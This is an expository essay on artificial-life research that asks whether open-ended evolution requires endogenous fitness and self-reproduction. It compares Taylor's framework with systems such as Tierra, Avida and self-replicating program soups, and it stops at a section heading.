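# Does open-ended evolution require endogenous fitness?

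## What open-ended evolution and endogenous fitness mean

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling into a final state. Life on Earth is the usual example. Over roughly four billion years it has gone from single cells to forests, insects and people, and nothing suggests that evolution has finished. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living processes by building them in software, machines or chemistry, have wanted the same from their own systems since the first experiments with digital evolution in the 1950s. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems instead reach a plateau of complexity.

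One old explanation for why artificial systems fall short of open-ended evolution is that their designers decide what counts as fit. In most of these systems, a person writes a rule that scores each organism, and the high scorers reproduce. In nature, the number of descendants an organism leaves depends on its own workings, its neighbours and its surroundings. Endogenous fitness, also called intrinsic or implicit fitness, is reproductive success determined in this way, by processes inside the evolving system. The explanation holds that open-ended evolution requires it. Whether that is right depends a lot on what has to be inside the system, because "endogenous fitness" can mean several different things.

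The term "open-ended" is also ambiguous. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* that an "end" can be a stopping point or a goal. A roll of the dice has no goal but stops almost at once, while a system in a repeating cycle never stops but does nothing new. Biological evolution has neither a stopping point nor a goal, and most people in the field are looking for that combination. Some definitions also require organisms to grow more complex over time, but others do not, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus.

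### Selection with and without a selector

Evolution by selection needs variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more offspring than others). In a grazed field, for example, some grass plants grow low and others tall. Seedlings of low plants tend to grow low, and sheep eat the tall plants before they set seed. After enough generations, natural selection has made the field mostly low grass without anyone planning it. If a gardener who likes a short lawn sows seed only from the lowest plants, the lawn ends up much the same, but this is breeding because a person decided which variants to copy.

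The seed carries a genotype, which is the inherited description. The phenotype is the plant that grows from the seed, including everything the plant does. Selection acts on phenotypes, but the next generation inherits the genotype.

A genetic algorithm is a computer program that imitates breeding. The review *Evolutionary robotics* describes how the process works for robots. The program translates each genotype into a robot part, a controller or a whole body, puts the robot in its environment, lets it act for a while, and computes a fitness value from what it did. The program uses these values to choose parents, then makes the next generation through random mutation and crossover (the mixing of two parents' genotypes). It repeats this cycle until it meets a stopping criterion. The fitness function is the rule that turns behaviour into a number, and a simple one could measure the distance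 a robot walks in a minute.

"Fitness" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In a genetic algorithm, the fitness value comes first and causes reproduction. In biology, as Banzhaf and colleagues remark, fitness is differential reproductive success, which one can assess only in retrospect, by seeing who left descendants.

Artificial systems can work in a way similar to biological ones. Bedau and Seymour (1995), in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, used a two-dimensional world with a resource that the program periodically replenished. Agents survived and reproduced according to how well they found the resource and how their internal metabolism ran, so the program did not need to rank them. But such models may still contain a designer's score. Banzhaf and colleagues complain that the switch to implicit fitness is sometimes only a change of words, with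 "accumulating energy" replacing "increasing a score". A test for endogenous fitness therefore has to do more than check whether the code contains a variable named fitness.

### Three processes

Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019) offers a more precise framework. It splits evolution into three processes that every evolutionary system must somehow carry out: making a phenotype, evaluating it, and reproducing it with variation. Taylor gives a formula for each process. The formulas are more notation than theory, since nobody solves them, but writing them out requires listing what each process depends on.

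Generation comes first:

$$p = M_L(g, c_a, c_b)$$

Here $g$ is the genotype, $p$ is the phenotype, and $M$ is the map from genotype to phenotype. The subscript $L$ is the fixed laws of the world, such as chemistry for a cell or the processor's rules for executing instructions for an evolving program. The abiotic context $c_a$ is the non-living surroundings, and the biotic context $c_b$ is the influence of other organisms. For example, a seed that sprouts in a neighbour's shade grows into a different plant than it would in the open, and $c_b$ represents the neighbour's effect.

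Next is evaluation:

$$(l, \bar{s}_r, \bar{p}_m) = E_L(p, c_a, c_b)$$

The evaluation function $E$ takes the phenotype in its context and returns the facts that matter for evolution: its lifetime $l$, its reproduction schedule $\bar{s}_r$ (how many times it reproduces, and when), and its set of mates $\bar{p}_m$, which is empty for an organism that reproduces alone. These outputs also depend on the laws $L$, since aerodynamics helps determine whether a bird of a given shape can fly. None of the outputs is a fitness score. A genetic algorithm computes one as an intermediate step, whereas in the grazed field lifetimes and reproduction are determined without one.

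Last, reproduction:

$$g' = R_L^{\bar{s}_r}(p, \bar{p}_m)$$

The reproduction function $R$ takes the parent and its mates and returns a new genotype $g'$, usually with some changes. The superscript means that the schedule from the previous step determines when $R$ applies, and $L$ may include, for example, a global mutation rate. Taylor makes $R$ depend on the phenotype $p$, which he assumes has access to its own genotype. The formula therefore also covers the inheritance of characteristics a parent acquired during its life.

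The $c_b$ inside $E$ is the term that matters for the dispute about endogenous fitness. If $E$ depends on $c_b$, every change in the population can change every organism's prospects, so evolution alters the conditions under which it continues. Otherwise, an organism's prospects are the same whoever else is alive.

### Several switches, not one

Taylor calls each of $M$, $E$ and $R$ intrinsic if it runs on the parts and dynamics of the system itself, and extrinsic if it runs on special-purpose code that acts on the system from outside. Banzhaf and colleagues call extrinsic mechanisms "shortcuts", because the designer writes in directly what would otherwise have to emerge from lower levels. They don't object to shortcuts in themselves, because simulating everything from the bottom up takes too much computation, and they know of no artificial life simulator that does without them.

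According to Taylor, the advantage of an internal process is that it is made of the system's own parts and so can itself evolve. A designer could write code that adjusts, for example, how genotypes mutate during a run, but mutation would then change only in the ways the code provides. If organisms carry their own copying machinery, mutations can alter that machinery and even how readily it evolves.

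Two artificial systems help show how the switches combine. Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is a world of computer programs that copy themselves in a shared memory. In Geb, by Alastair Channon, simulated agents have evolving neural networks, and their success depends on how they interact with one another. The classifications below follow Taylor for evaluation and generation in both systems, and for reproduction in Geb.

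| System | Generation ($M$) | Evaluation ($E$) | Reproduction ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical genetic algorithm | outside: the designer's decoding rule | outside: a fitness function | outside: the algorithm copies and mutates |
| Geb | outside | inside: agents affect each other's success | outside |
| Tierra | outside: a hard-coded virtual processor | inside: programs live and copy in a shared memory | inside: each program copies itself |
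| Bacteria bred for a task | inside | outside: the experimenter selects | inside |
| Life on Earth | inside | inside | inside |

The bacteria example comes from *Evolution of Things* (2011), which discusses how to evolve physical objects. Building robots that give birth to robots is a huge engineering problem, whereas bacteria reproduce by themselves, so an experimenter who wants a bacterium for some medical or chemical job only has to supply the evaluation and selection. Geb has the opposite combination, with endogenous evaluation but no self-reproduction. Since both combinations are possible, evidence that one of these properties matters is not evidence that the other does.

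Fitness can also depend partly on the designer's rules and partly on the population. Taylor puts Tierra's evaluation inside the system, while Banzhaf and colleagues cite Tierra in discussing explicit fitness, as a system in which all the individuals share a resource. I think both can be right, because a designer can write the rule by which organisms take up a resource while the rest of the population still determines how much any one of them gets. Banzhaf and colleagues rely on this point when they answer the many authors who say that explicit fitness precludes open-endedness. They think explicit fitness can allow it, provided that organisms interact so that the same phenotype can do well in one neighbourhood and badly in another.

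Whether evaluation counts as "inside" also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. For a herd of cows, farming is external evaluation. But farmers evolved in the same biosphere as cows, so Taylor counts farming as a case in which the system changes its own evaluation function. For the necessity claim, the useful boundary is the evolving population. External evaluation then means a rule, fixed by the designer outside the population, that determines which individuals reproduce.

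A fitness rule can be entirely external without expressing anyone's goal. One example is Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, described in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). It computes fitness with a hash function, a standard piece of software that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number.

### Three grades of novelty

A system may keep producing new things and still be dull, so it matters what sort of novelty a theory promises. Taylor distinguishes three grades, adapting a scheme from Banzhaf and colleagues. His examples imagine a simulated world of evolving creatures:

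- *Exploratory novelty* is a new combination of known parts or a new value of a known quantity, such as a creature with limbs of a length not seen before.
- *Expansive novelty* is a new instance of a known concept. Creatures start to walk on legs where all earlier ones slithered; both are ways of moving forward over land.
- *Transformational novelty* brings in a new concept. Creatures take to the air in a world that had only known movement on the ground.

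The grades depend on the observer's description of the system. An observer whose description already included flight would not count the first flying creature as transformational. Banzhaf and colleagues update the description as they go, so only the first case of a new concept gets the top grade. Taylor measures against the description at the start, so later cases get the top grade too.

They also disagree about the bottom grade, which matters more. Banzhaf and colleagues don't count endless exploratory novelty as open-ended, but Taylor does, because a finite space of possible organisms can still be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe. He is interested in this *effective* open-endedness rather than the *theoretical* kind, which would go on for ever. However, his choice means counting some systems as open-ended that almost nobody would call an achievement.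 *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), the report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, records Channon's example of strings of bits that can grow and that will go on producing new adaptations indefinitely in an environment that favours longer strings.

The theoretical case for endogenous fitness can be made with a fitness landscape, a terrain in which each location is a possible organism and the height is its reproductive success. If individuals don't interact and $E$ and $R$ never change, the population climbs to a nearby peak and stays there. If organisms can evolve their own $M$ or $R$, they may be able to reach other peaks, but Taylor argues that the climb still ends once they are all at the top of a fixed landscape. For the climb to continue, the landscape has to keep changing. Organisms can change it by altering their physical surroundings (which changes $c_a$) or by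 evolving as each other's predators, prey and competitors (which changes $c_b$).

This is a decent argument for evaluation that responds to the population, but Taylor says it supports only exploratory open-endedness. A shifting landscape keeps a population moving through the space of possible phenotypes but doesn't enlarge that space. For the two higher grades, he looks to the materials that organisms are made of and the laws of their world. One route is parts with several properties, so that a structure that evolved for one job turns out to be useful for a very different one. Another is building blocks that gain new functions when combined, as when a chain of amino acids forms rhodopsin, a protein that responds to light. He offers these suggestions tentatively, but if he is right, a system could have fully endogenous fitness and still never produce anything like the origin of flight, because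 the materials and laws of its world don't allow it.

Even the exploratory argument has a weakness. At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo proposed that open-endedness is a property of fitness landscapes and not of the evolutionary process, and that changing environments, coevolution and organisms' effects on their surroundings might not be needed. He tentatively suggested bigger search spaces, richer fitness functions, larger populations, weaker selection and more computer time. Taylor's population eventually halts at the top of a fixed landscape, but if the goal is effective open-endedness, a fixed landscape that takes longer than the age of the universe to climb would do just as well. Whether populations on such landscapes keep climbing or get stuck early is an empirical question.

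### How strong is the claim?

People who say that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness may mean at least three things.

The weakest version requires only that there be no fixed objective. Cisneros (2022) gives the usual reason in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*. The path to a complex result often leads through steps that look like moves in the wrong direction, so a system that rewards visible progress toward a goal will discard them. Novelty search, which rewards organisms for behaving differently from earlier ones, satisfies this version because it has no fixed target. But Taylor classes its evaluation as extrinsic, since the designer supplies the method for calculating novelty.

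A stronger version requires evaluation to arise from interactions within the population. In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* (2000), Channon and Damper call artificial selection, including traditional genetic algorithms, "fundamentally inadequate" for the long-term emergence of complex behaviour, and want natural selection instead. Geb meets this stronger requirement even though code outside the agents does the reproducing, but novelty search does not.

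The strongest version also requires organisms to reproduce themselves. Ray, who rejected artificial selection, built Tierra on self-copying programs, and Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, puts "robustly reproductive individuals" first among the features he considers necessary. He asks for individuals that catalyse the production of copies, which could include some that cannot build an offspring unaided. Published lists of conditions differ. Taylor's has five, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four in 2014, including a minimum requirement for reproduction, and the York report gathers candidates without settling on a list.

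An experiment can therefore refute one version of the claim but not another. For example, a system that kept producing convincing novelty under external evaluation, with no fixed objective, would refute the two stronger versions but not the weakest.

All three are claims that an ingredient is necessary for open-ended evolution. If the ingredient were sufficient, any system that had it would be bound to be open-ended. Hardly anyone defends sufficiency now, and recent work makes it look untenable. In a small simulation in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), patterns form at random and the stable ones last longer. That alone produces selection pressure, with no fitness function and no copying from a template, and the population becomes concentrated on a few long-lived patterns. The paper notes that this does not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

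In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) went further and gradually removed the fitness function from an evolving population over 10,000 generations. Evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 82%. In all seven, the organisms' complexity levelled off. It is also debatable how much of the designer's control was removed, because Genesis still chose survivors by comparing organisms on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction. It also used a separate controller to keep the proportion of viable organisms within a target range, and an archive to restore old genotypes when novelty ran low. Removing either the controller or the archive raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%. By Taylor's test, much of the evaluation in Genesis is still extrinsic, so the experiment shows that removing the fitness function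 is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about what fully endogenous evaluation would do.

It is much harder to test whether endogenous fitness is necessary. One undisputed case of open-ended evolution without it would show that it isn't, but failed genetic algorithms can't show that it is, however many there are, particularly since systems with endogenous fitness have stalled too. Some participants at York suspected that existing systems need only more time and space.

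Biological evolution is the only case broadly agreed to be open-ended, and Packard and colleagues report that most scientists believe it is. Guillaume Beslon, however, argued at York that life cannot keep producing new levels of organisation, such as cells joining into bodies, forever, because each higher level has fewer individuals for selection to work on. Geb and one other artificial ecosystem have passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution that the fossil record also passes, but Banzhaf and colleagues question the test because the artificial systems that pass it are so far from nature's diversity and complexity.

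Fitness in life on Earth is entirely endogenous. Life also has an extremely rich chemistry, enormous populations and a history of four billion years. Because it is our only example of open-ended evolution and has all of these features together, we can't tell which of them its open-endedness depended on. Endogenous fitness could be essential, or it could be incidental, with the chemistry responsible instead.

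A second agreed case of open-ended evolution would help, especially one with a different combination of features. Mark Bedau has proposed human technology, citing patent records. Inventions do not copy themselves, and people deliberately direct much of their development, so if technology counts, self-reproduction is not necessary for open-ended evolution in general. Someone who holds the strongest version of the requirement can reply that the people who design, choose and copy inventions are part of the system, which returns the argument to where the system's boundary lies. Artificial systems have an advantage over both cases because an experimenter can change one feature and keep the others fixed.

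## Organisms that copy themselves

Experimenters can change what does the copying. In a genetic algorithm, the software that runs the experiment copies the winners. The strongest version of the claim about endogenous fitness is that organisms must copy themselves. Several artificial worlds nearly meet that condition, and one recent experiment directly compares self-copying with copying by the system.

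### The arguments for self-reproduction

Norman Packard made an early case for endogenous fitness in 1988, with a model whose agents sense nearby resources and move in response. Bedau and Seymour used similar resource-seeking agents. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, cites Packard among those who think that avoiding an explicit fitness function is a key ingredient of open-ended evolution. This argument concerns how organisms are evaluated, so it would apply equally well if the computer, rather than the organisms, did the copying.

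In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) observed that most evolutionary simulations evolve data structures with a fixed set of genes, each with a fixed set of variants. These structures can't copy themselves, so the simulator copies those that survive selection. Ray argued that the simulator must then also determine in advance how selection works, and that such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". Creatures that copy themselves would discover ways of exploiting one another that no designer would think of, and each of these would create a new way of being fit. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he "gave up control of the system to evolving entities".

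The weak step in this argument is from copying to selection. A simulator that copies organisms needs a rule for when to copy them, but the rule can be as simple as "copy whichever agent wins the encounter", which leaves the organisms to determine who wins. In Geb, evaluation is endogenous even though outside code does the copying. Self-reproduction doesn't guarantee creative selection either. Taylor points out that organisms can discover new ways to exploit each other only if their world lets new kinds of interaction evolve, and a world of self-copying organisms may not. Ray's argument therefore supports endogenous evaluation better than it supports self-reproduction.

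Taylor's point that only built-in processes can evolve freely applies more directly to copying, and it also covers how a genotype develops into a body. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* therefore treats self-reproduction as a matter of degree. The more of generation, evaluation and reproduction the system itself carries out, the more its organisms count as self-reproducing.

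Copying machinery that can evolve can also break. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in the late 1940s, and Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, explains his solution. Von Neumann's machine has a constructor $A$, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier $B$, which duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller $C$, which operates them both. Write $\phi(X)$ for the description of a machine $X$. If the description also covers some additional machinery $D$, the machine produces an offspring that has $D$ as well:

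$$A+B+C+\phi(A+B+C+D) \longrightarrow A+B+C+D+\phi(A+B+C+D)$$

A mutation in the part of the description that covers $D$ changes the offspring's additional machinery, but the offspring can still reproduce because $A$, $B$ and $C$ are intact. The copier works on descriptions of any length, so the design sets no upper limit on complexity. Von Neumann showed how machines could become more complicated, but he didn't explain what would drive them to do so.

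The computer scientist Lee Spector coined the term *autoconstructive evolution* for systems in which programs build their own offspring and so control part of the evolutionary process. In his programming language Push, a program has a separate stack for each type of data, and one of these types is program code. The code on that stack when the program stops running is its offspring. A program can therefore copy itself exactly, copy a part of itself or write something else, and its offspring inherit its way of producing variation. Preliminary evidence suggests that the way programs make offspring changes substantially over a run. Spector has applied the method to problem solving, where a person still sets the problem.

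### Tierra

Ray put his argument into practice with Tierra. He ran it on a computer simulated in software, partly because almost any mutation to ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work. He also worried that programs evolving in the code of real machines could turn into viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their genotypes would keep changing.

Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, so a program jumps to another piece of code by giving a short pattern instead of an address. The pattern is made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, and the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray took the idea from molecules in a cell, which find each other by matching shapes.

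A run starts with a single ancestor program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote by hand. It sits in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 programs of that length. Every program has its own simulated processor, and the system gives each processor a small slice of time in turn. The ancestor copies itself, one instruction at a time, into a new part of the memory. Parent and offspring then both keep copying themselves. Only the program itself can write to its own stretch of memory, but other programs can read and execute the instructions there.

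Variation comes from random changes to instructions and from processors that occasionally execute an instruction wrongly, including the instruction to copy. When the memory fills up, a part of the system that Ray named the reaper starts removing programs. It mostly removes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. The system never ranks programs by what they can do. Programs that copy themselves quickly and avoid the reaper leave more descendants.

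Ray's ancestor soon had descendants that copied themselves faster. Some were barely a third as long, so they had fewer instructions to copy. In other runs, programs evolved copying methods that needed fewer processor cycles to copy a program of the same length. The copying loop could improve only because it was part of the genotype, which supports Taylor's point about built-in processes.

The more famous results came from interactions between programs. Short programs appeared that could not reproduce alone and instead used a neighbour's copying code to copy themselves. Hosts that resisted these parasites appeared later, as did hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites for their own reproduction. Ray had not programmed any of these interactions. His 1991 paper described the community as already exhibiting open-ended evolution.

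Taylor reports from Ray's later accounts that each run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were selectively neutral, meaning that they made no difference to reproductive success. According to Taylor, this lack of continuing innovation, in Tierra and in other systems, led to open-ended evolution becoming a research field.

In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor argues that parasites appeared because Ray's design had made them very easy for evolution to find. A search for a pattern can run past the end of a program into its neighbour's memory, so a program that has lost its copying code can use the neighbour's. Once evolution had found the few tricks the language allowed, it could do little except make the code more efficient. Tierran programs also create their offspring out of nothing. They can read a neighbour's instructions but cannot take them, so they never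 compete for the material they are made of.

Tierra's small memory may have contributed too. Taylor considers whether much larger and longer runs would show more, but thinks the design of such worlds has more fundamental problems. Tierra had self-copying organisms and no fitness function, yet it still stopped producing novelty, so self-reproduction was not sufficient for open-ended evolution.

### Avida

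Selection in Tierra depends largely on how fast a program can copy itself. In 1993, Ofria, Brown and Adami developed a related system, Avida, in which programs also copy themselves, but the experimenter can choose particular computations to reward. A program that performs them receives more processor time, which lets it copy itself sooner.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to investigate how evolution produces features that need many parts working together. Their programs could read in strings of 32 bits, combine them and output the result. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. The experimenters rewarded nine logic functions, most of which a program has to build from several NAND steps. The hardest was EQU, which outputs a 1 at each position where two strings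 agree and a 0 where they differ. EQU takes at least five NAND steps, and a program gets no reward for it if even one bit of the output is wrong.

A program's fitness, its expected rate of reproduction, was

$$W = \frac{L}{E} \times \prod_i r_i$$

where $L$ is the length of its genome, $E$ is the energy it needs to make an offspring (one unit per instruction executed), and $r_i$ is the reward for each function it performs. Longer genomes receive energy in proportion to their length, which offsets the cost of copying them. The rewards ran from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. Because they multiply, a program that performed all nine functions had a claim to $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much energy as a program of the same length that performed none.

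Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. The ancestor had 50 instructions. Fifteen of them were for copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which gave mutations some spare room to work with. Each newborn program displaced an occupant of a nearby cell or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size. The experimenters then varied which functions earned a reward:

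| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and the simpler functions, except one or two | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 combinations of missing rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, so no particular simpler function was essential. But it never evolved when only EQU earned a reward, even though those populations tried more genotypes on average (about 21 million, against 12 million when every function earned a reward).

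One population's history shows why the simpler functions mattered. EQU appeared there at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor, in a program of 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Some mutations along the way reduced fitness, including one that knocked out the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half, one step before EQU appeared. When the experimenters reversed that mutation in the program that had just gained EQU, the program lost EQU.

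The programs in every row of the table copied themselves, but whether EQU evolved depended on which rewards the experimenters had chosen. This result is hard to reconcile with Ray's hope that self-copying organisms would invent their own fitness functions. Avida's programs could use their neighbours in any way the system allowed, but they became more complex because of a graded series of rewards that people had put there. Taylor also objects that the drive for complexity came from the designers.

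Lenski and colleagues wanted to know how one complex feature could arise. They weren't trying to produce open-ended evolution, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure to do so. They also had no populations in which the system, rather than the organisms, did the copying, so their experiment doesn't show whether EQU would have evolved just as often without self-reproduction. It does show that self-copying can operate together with tasks set by a designer.

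### Self-copying from random programs

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and the Avida populations also began with a hand-written program, so in both worlds evolution modified a copying procedure that a person had supplied. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, and waited to see whether self-copying would arise.

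The main language in their experiments, BFF, is very small. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or loop. In each round, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a single string of 128 bytes, runs it, and cuts it in half again. The number of programs never changes. A self-copier $S$ reproduces by overwriting its partner $F$, which serves as its food:

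$$S + F \longrightarrow 2S$$

The soup has no fitness function or tasks, yet self-copiers took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They were seldom present at the start. Only 3 of another 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a working self-copier. Turning off random mutation barely changed how often takeovers happened. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

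Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, have since revised that conclusion, although the two teams overlap. The earlier work could only detect self-copiers after they had taken over, when the soup became much easier to compress. The newer work tests each program individually by running it next to random bytes, repeating this with the resulting copy for a total of five runs, and checking how much of the program survives. By this test, the soup goes through about 5 million programs on average before the first self-copier appears. Drawing programs completely at random takes about 29 million, but if half of the bytes drawn are instructions, it takes only about 450,000. Interaction between programs is thus not an especially good way to find a self-copier, but it does let one spread. Programs that never meet will also produce self-copiers from time to time, but these have nothing to overwrite.

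Self-copying doesn't arise easily in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and found no self-copiers after billions of executions, though those they planted spread quickly. The shortest self-copier they managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. They suspect that self-copiers of this length are too rare to arise by chance, and that length is not the only obstacle.

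These soups show that a designer need not provide the copying procedure, but they don't show that novelty continues once copying has begun. Some further evolution does occur. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, one kind of self-copier often replaced another in waves, and several kinds sometimes coexisted. The researchers call their evidence for increasingly complex dynamics anecdotal.

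### Tasks in the soup

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs in a Z80 soup a task besides copying, which was to evaluate polynomials. The soup has 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided among 32 niches. Each niche is a 128 by 128 grid of programs with its own polynomial, such as $2n$, $n^2+n$ or $n^3$. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program needs loops of repeated addition to evaluate the harder polynomials.

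Before a program can interact with another, the system tests it on three inputs. The program then gets to interact with probability

$$p = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.3\,\dfrac{k}{512} & \text{if all three answers are correct} \\ 0.3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the average number of instructions it executed during the test, up to a maximum of 512. The fraction is a "metabolic" cost, which penalises slow solutions. In 95% of cases, the partner is a neighbour in the same niche. Otherwise it can come from anywhere, which lets code travel between niches.

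A correct answer helps a program less in the soup than in Avida. An Avida program that solves a task gets more time to run the copying code it already has. In the soup, solving the polynomial only makes a program more likely to run alongside a partner. If it can't copy itself when it runs, it gains nothing, and a self-copier eventually overwrites it.

Cicala and colleagues found that random bytes evolved into programs that could both copy themselves and solve tasks. The first successful self-copiers were a long chain of paired instructions, each pair copying two bytes. The chain took up all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for anything else, so the number of solved tasks fell as these self-copiers spread. They were later replaced by self-copiers built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These need only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved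 tasks recovered and then grew.

The tasks sped up this change. Without them, LDIR copiers still took over because they withstand mutation better, but they did so more slowly, even though every program was free to interact each time it was selected. With LDIR and two related instructions disabled, programs evolved a more complicated copying loop that moves one byte at a time. That loop reliably replaced the early chains when there were tasks, but without tasks it had not finished replacing them after ten million rounds. The tasks therefore changed how programs reproduced, which could not have happened if the system had done the copying.

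Most programs responded to the metabolic cost by stopping as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, some programs also evolved to behave differently in the test and in an interaction. The system uses one register, a small store inside the processor, to pass the input during the test, and sets it to zero during interactions. Some programs stopped early only when the register was not zero, so they saved steps in the test and still copied themselves afterwards. Programs in Avida have evaded a test by detecting it in a similar way.

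Harder problems required contact between niches. When niches were completely separate, programs solved only linear polynomials, and too much mixing was also harmful. Devoting the whole population to a single task did not help either, even though it gave that task 32 times as many programs. Across all such runs, at most 15 of the simplest tasks were solvable. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. With a 5% chance of meeting a program from elsewhere, solutions to easy polynomials could spread into other niches and become the starting point for harder ones. This resembles the Avida result, except that the stepping stones were in neighbouring niches rather than in a single list of rewards.

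### Self-copying compared with copying by the system

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which programs did not have to copy themselves. When two programs interacted, the system simply replaced the second with an exact copy of the first. The niches, tasks and test were the same. With 2,000 runs of each version, the share of runs that solved a given task was as follows:

| Type of polynomial | Programs copy themselves | The system copies them |
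|---|---|---|
| Linear (18 tasks) | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic (10 tasks) | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic (4 tasks) | 4–7% | 21–31% |

Self-reproduction was a handicap for solving the tasks, probably because copying code takes up space in a 32-byte program and evolved copying makes errors. The evolution of compact copiers helped problem solving mainly by reducing this handicap, which programs that the system copied never had.

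Self-copying did have one apparent advantage. For each solved task, the researchers traced the parent niche, meaning the previously solved niche that had most recently passed material to the population that solved the task. A given task usually had the same parent niche from run to run when the system did the copying, but the parents varied more when programs copied themselves. The difference remained at every mutation rate they tried, so a noisier copying process doesn't seem to explain it. However, a lineage can pick up the label of a solved niche and later solve its own task with code from somewhere else, so the labels track the movement of copying programs and can't establish the source of a solution.

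A defender of self-reproduction could argue, perhaps rightly, that this variety matters more in the long run than success on 32 polynomials. A population that can approach a problem from several directions might be less likely to get stuck, and an experiment with a fixed list of tasks is unlikely to reveal that advantage. But Cicala and colleagues found more routes to the same solutions, not more kinds of solution, and they report a ceiling on complexity that they attribute partly to the length of the programs. Testing the strongest version of the claim would require a similar comparison in a world where novelty could continue, and nobody has yet run one.

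None of these worlds yet gives a reason to think that self-reproduction is enough for open-ended evolution, and the two with tasks show that it doesn't remove the designer from selection. The soup in which the system did the copying had only a short list of problems to solve, so its success on them is weak evidence about whether open-ended evolution could happen without self-reproduction.

### Is any of the copying really the organism's own?

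Thomas Miconi, who evolved populations of fighting virtual creatures, raised a more basic objection in 2008. He argued that even when organisms reproduce themselves, the programmer always has to design part of the reproduction process in advance. If he is right, no artificial system can fully satisfy the strongest version of the claim.

The worlds described above support his point. A Tierran program copies its instructions but not its processor, and the system supplies each newborn program with registers and a stack. The soups depend on the system even more, because it chooses the partners, joins them, runs the result and cuts it in half at the right place. Cicala and colleagues tested how well LDIR copiers withstand mutation, using an example that needs just four bytes for copying, but only because the system sets certain registers to zero before each run. *Computational Life* has no hand-written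 ancestor, but it still relies on a fixed interpreter, the software that gives each byte its meaning, as *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes.

Taylor answers that how much a programmer must design in advance depends on how the world represents its organisms. In Tierra, the rules of the world refer to programs, and the system keeps track of each one and gives it a processor. The designer must supply a procedure for copying any part of an organism that lies outside the shared memory, and that part can evolve only in ways the designer has allowed for. Under what Taylor calls full embodiment, an organism consists entirely of parts that obey the general laws of the world, and no rule refers to organisms. Nothing else in such a world could copy the organism, so it can reproduce only by copying itself. Someone still has to write the laws, but they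 play the same role as physics and chemistry do for a bacterium, and few people would deny that a bacterium reproduces itself because it relies on chemistry.

This is a good answer to the claim that some reproductive machinery must *always* be designed in advance. Taylor's argument for self-reproduction proves that an organism must reproduce itself if every part of it is to be free to evolve, but not that open-ended evolution requires such freedom. Taylor allows that designers with narrower aims may reasonably give up some of it.

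In practice, full embodiment has also made organisms fragile. Of the systems that Taylor reviewed, only von Neumann's and that of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of evolution on computers, are fully embodied, and the organisms in both are very sensitive to disturbance. An organism made only of ordinary parts has no protected memory, so it must maintain its own structure long enough to reproduce. Tierra's programs avoid this problem because the system protects their memory. Until someone builds a fully embodied world with sturdier organisms, a defender of the strongest version can blame Tierra's stall on the parts that Ray supplied.

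## A minimum requirement for reproduction instead of a score

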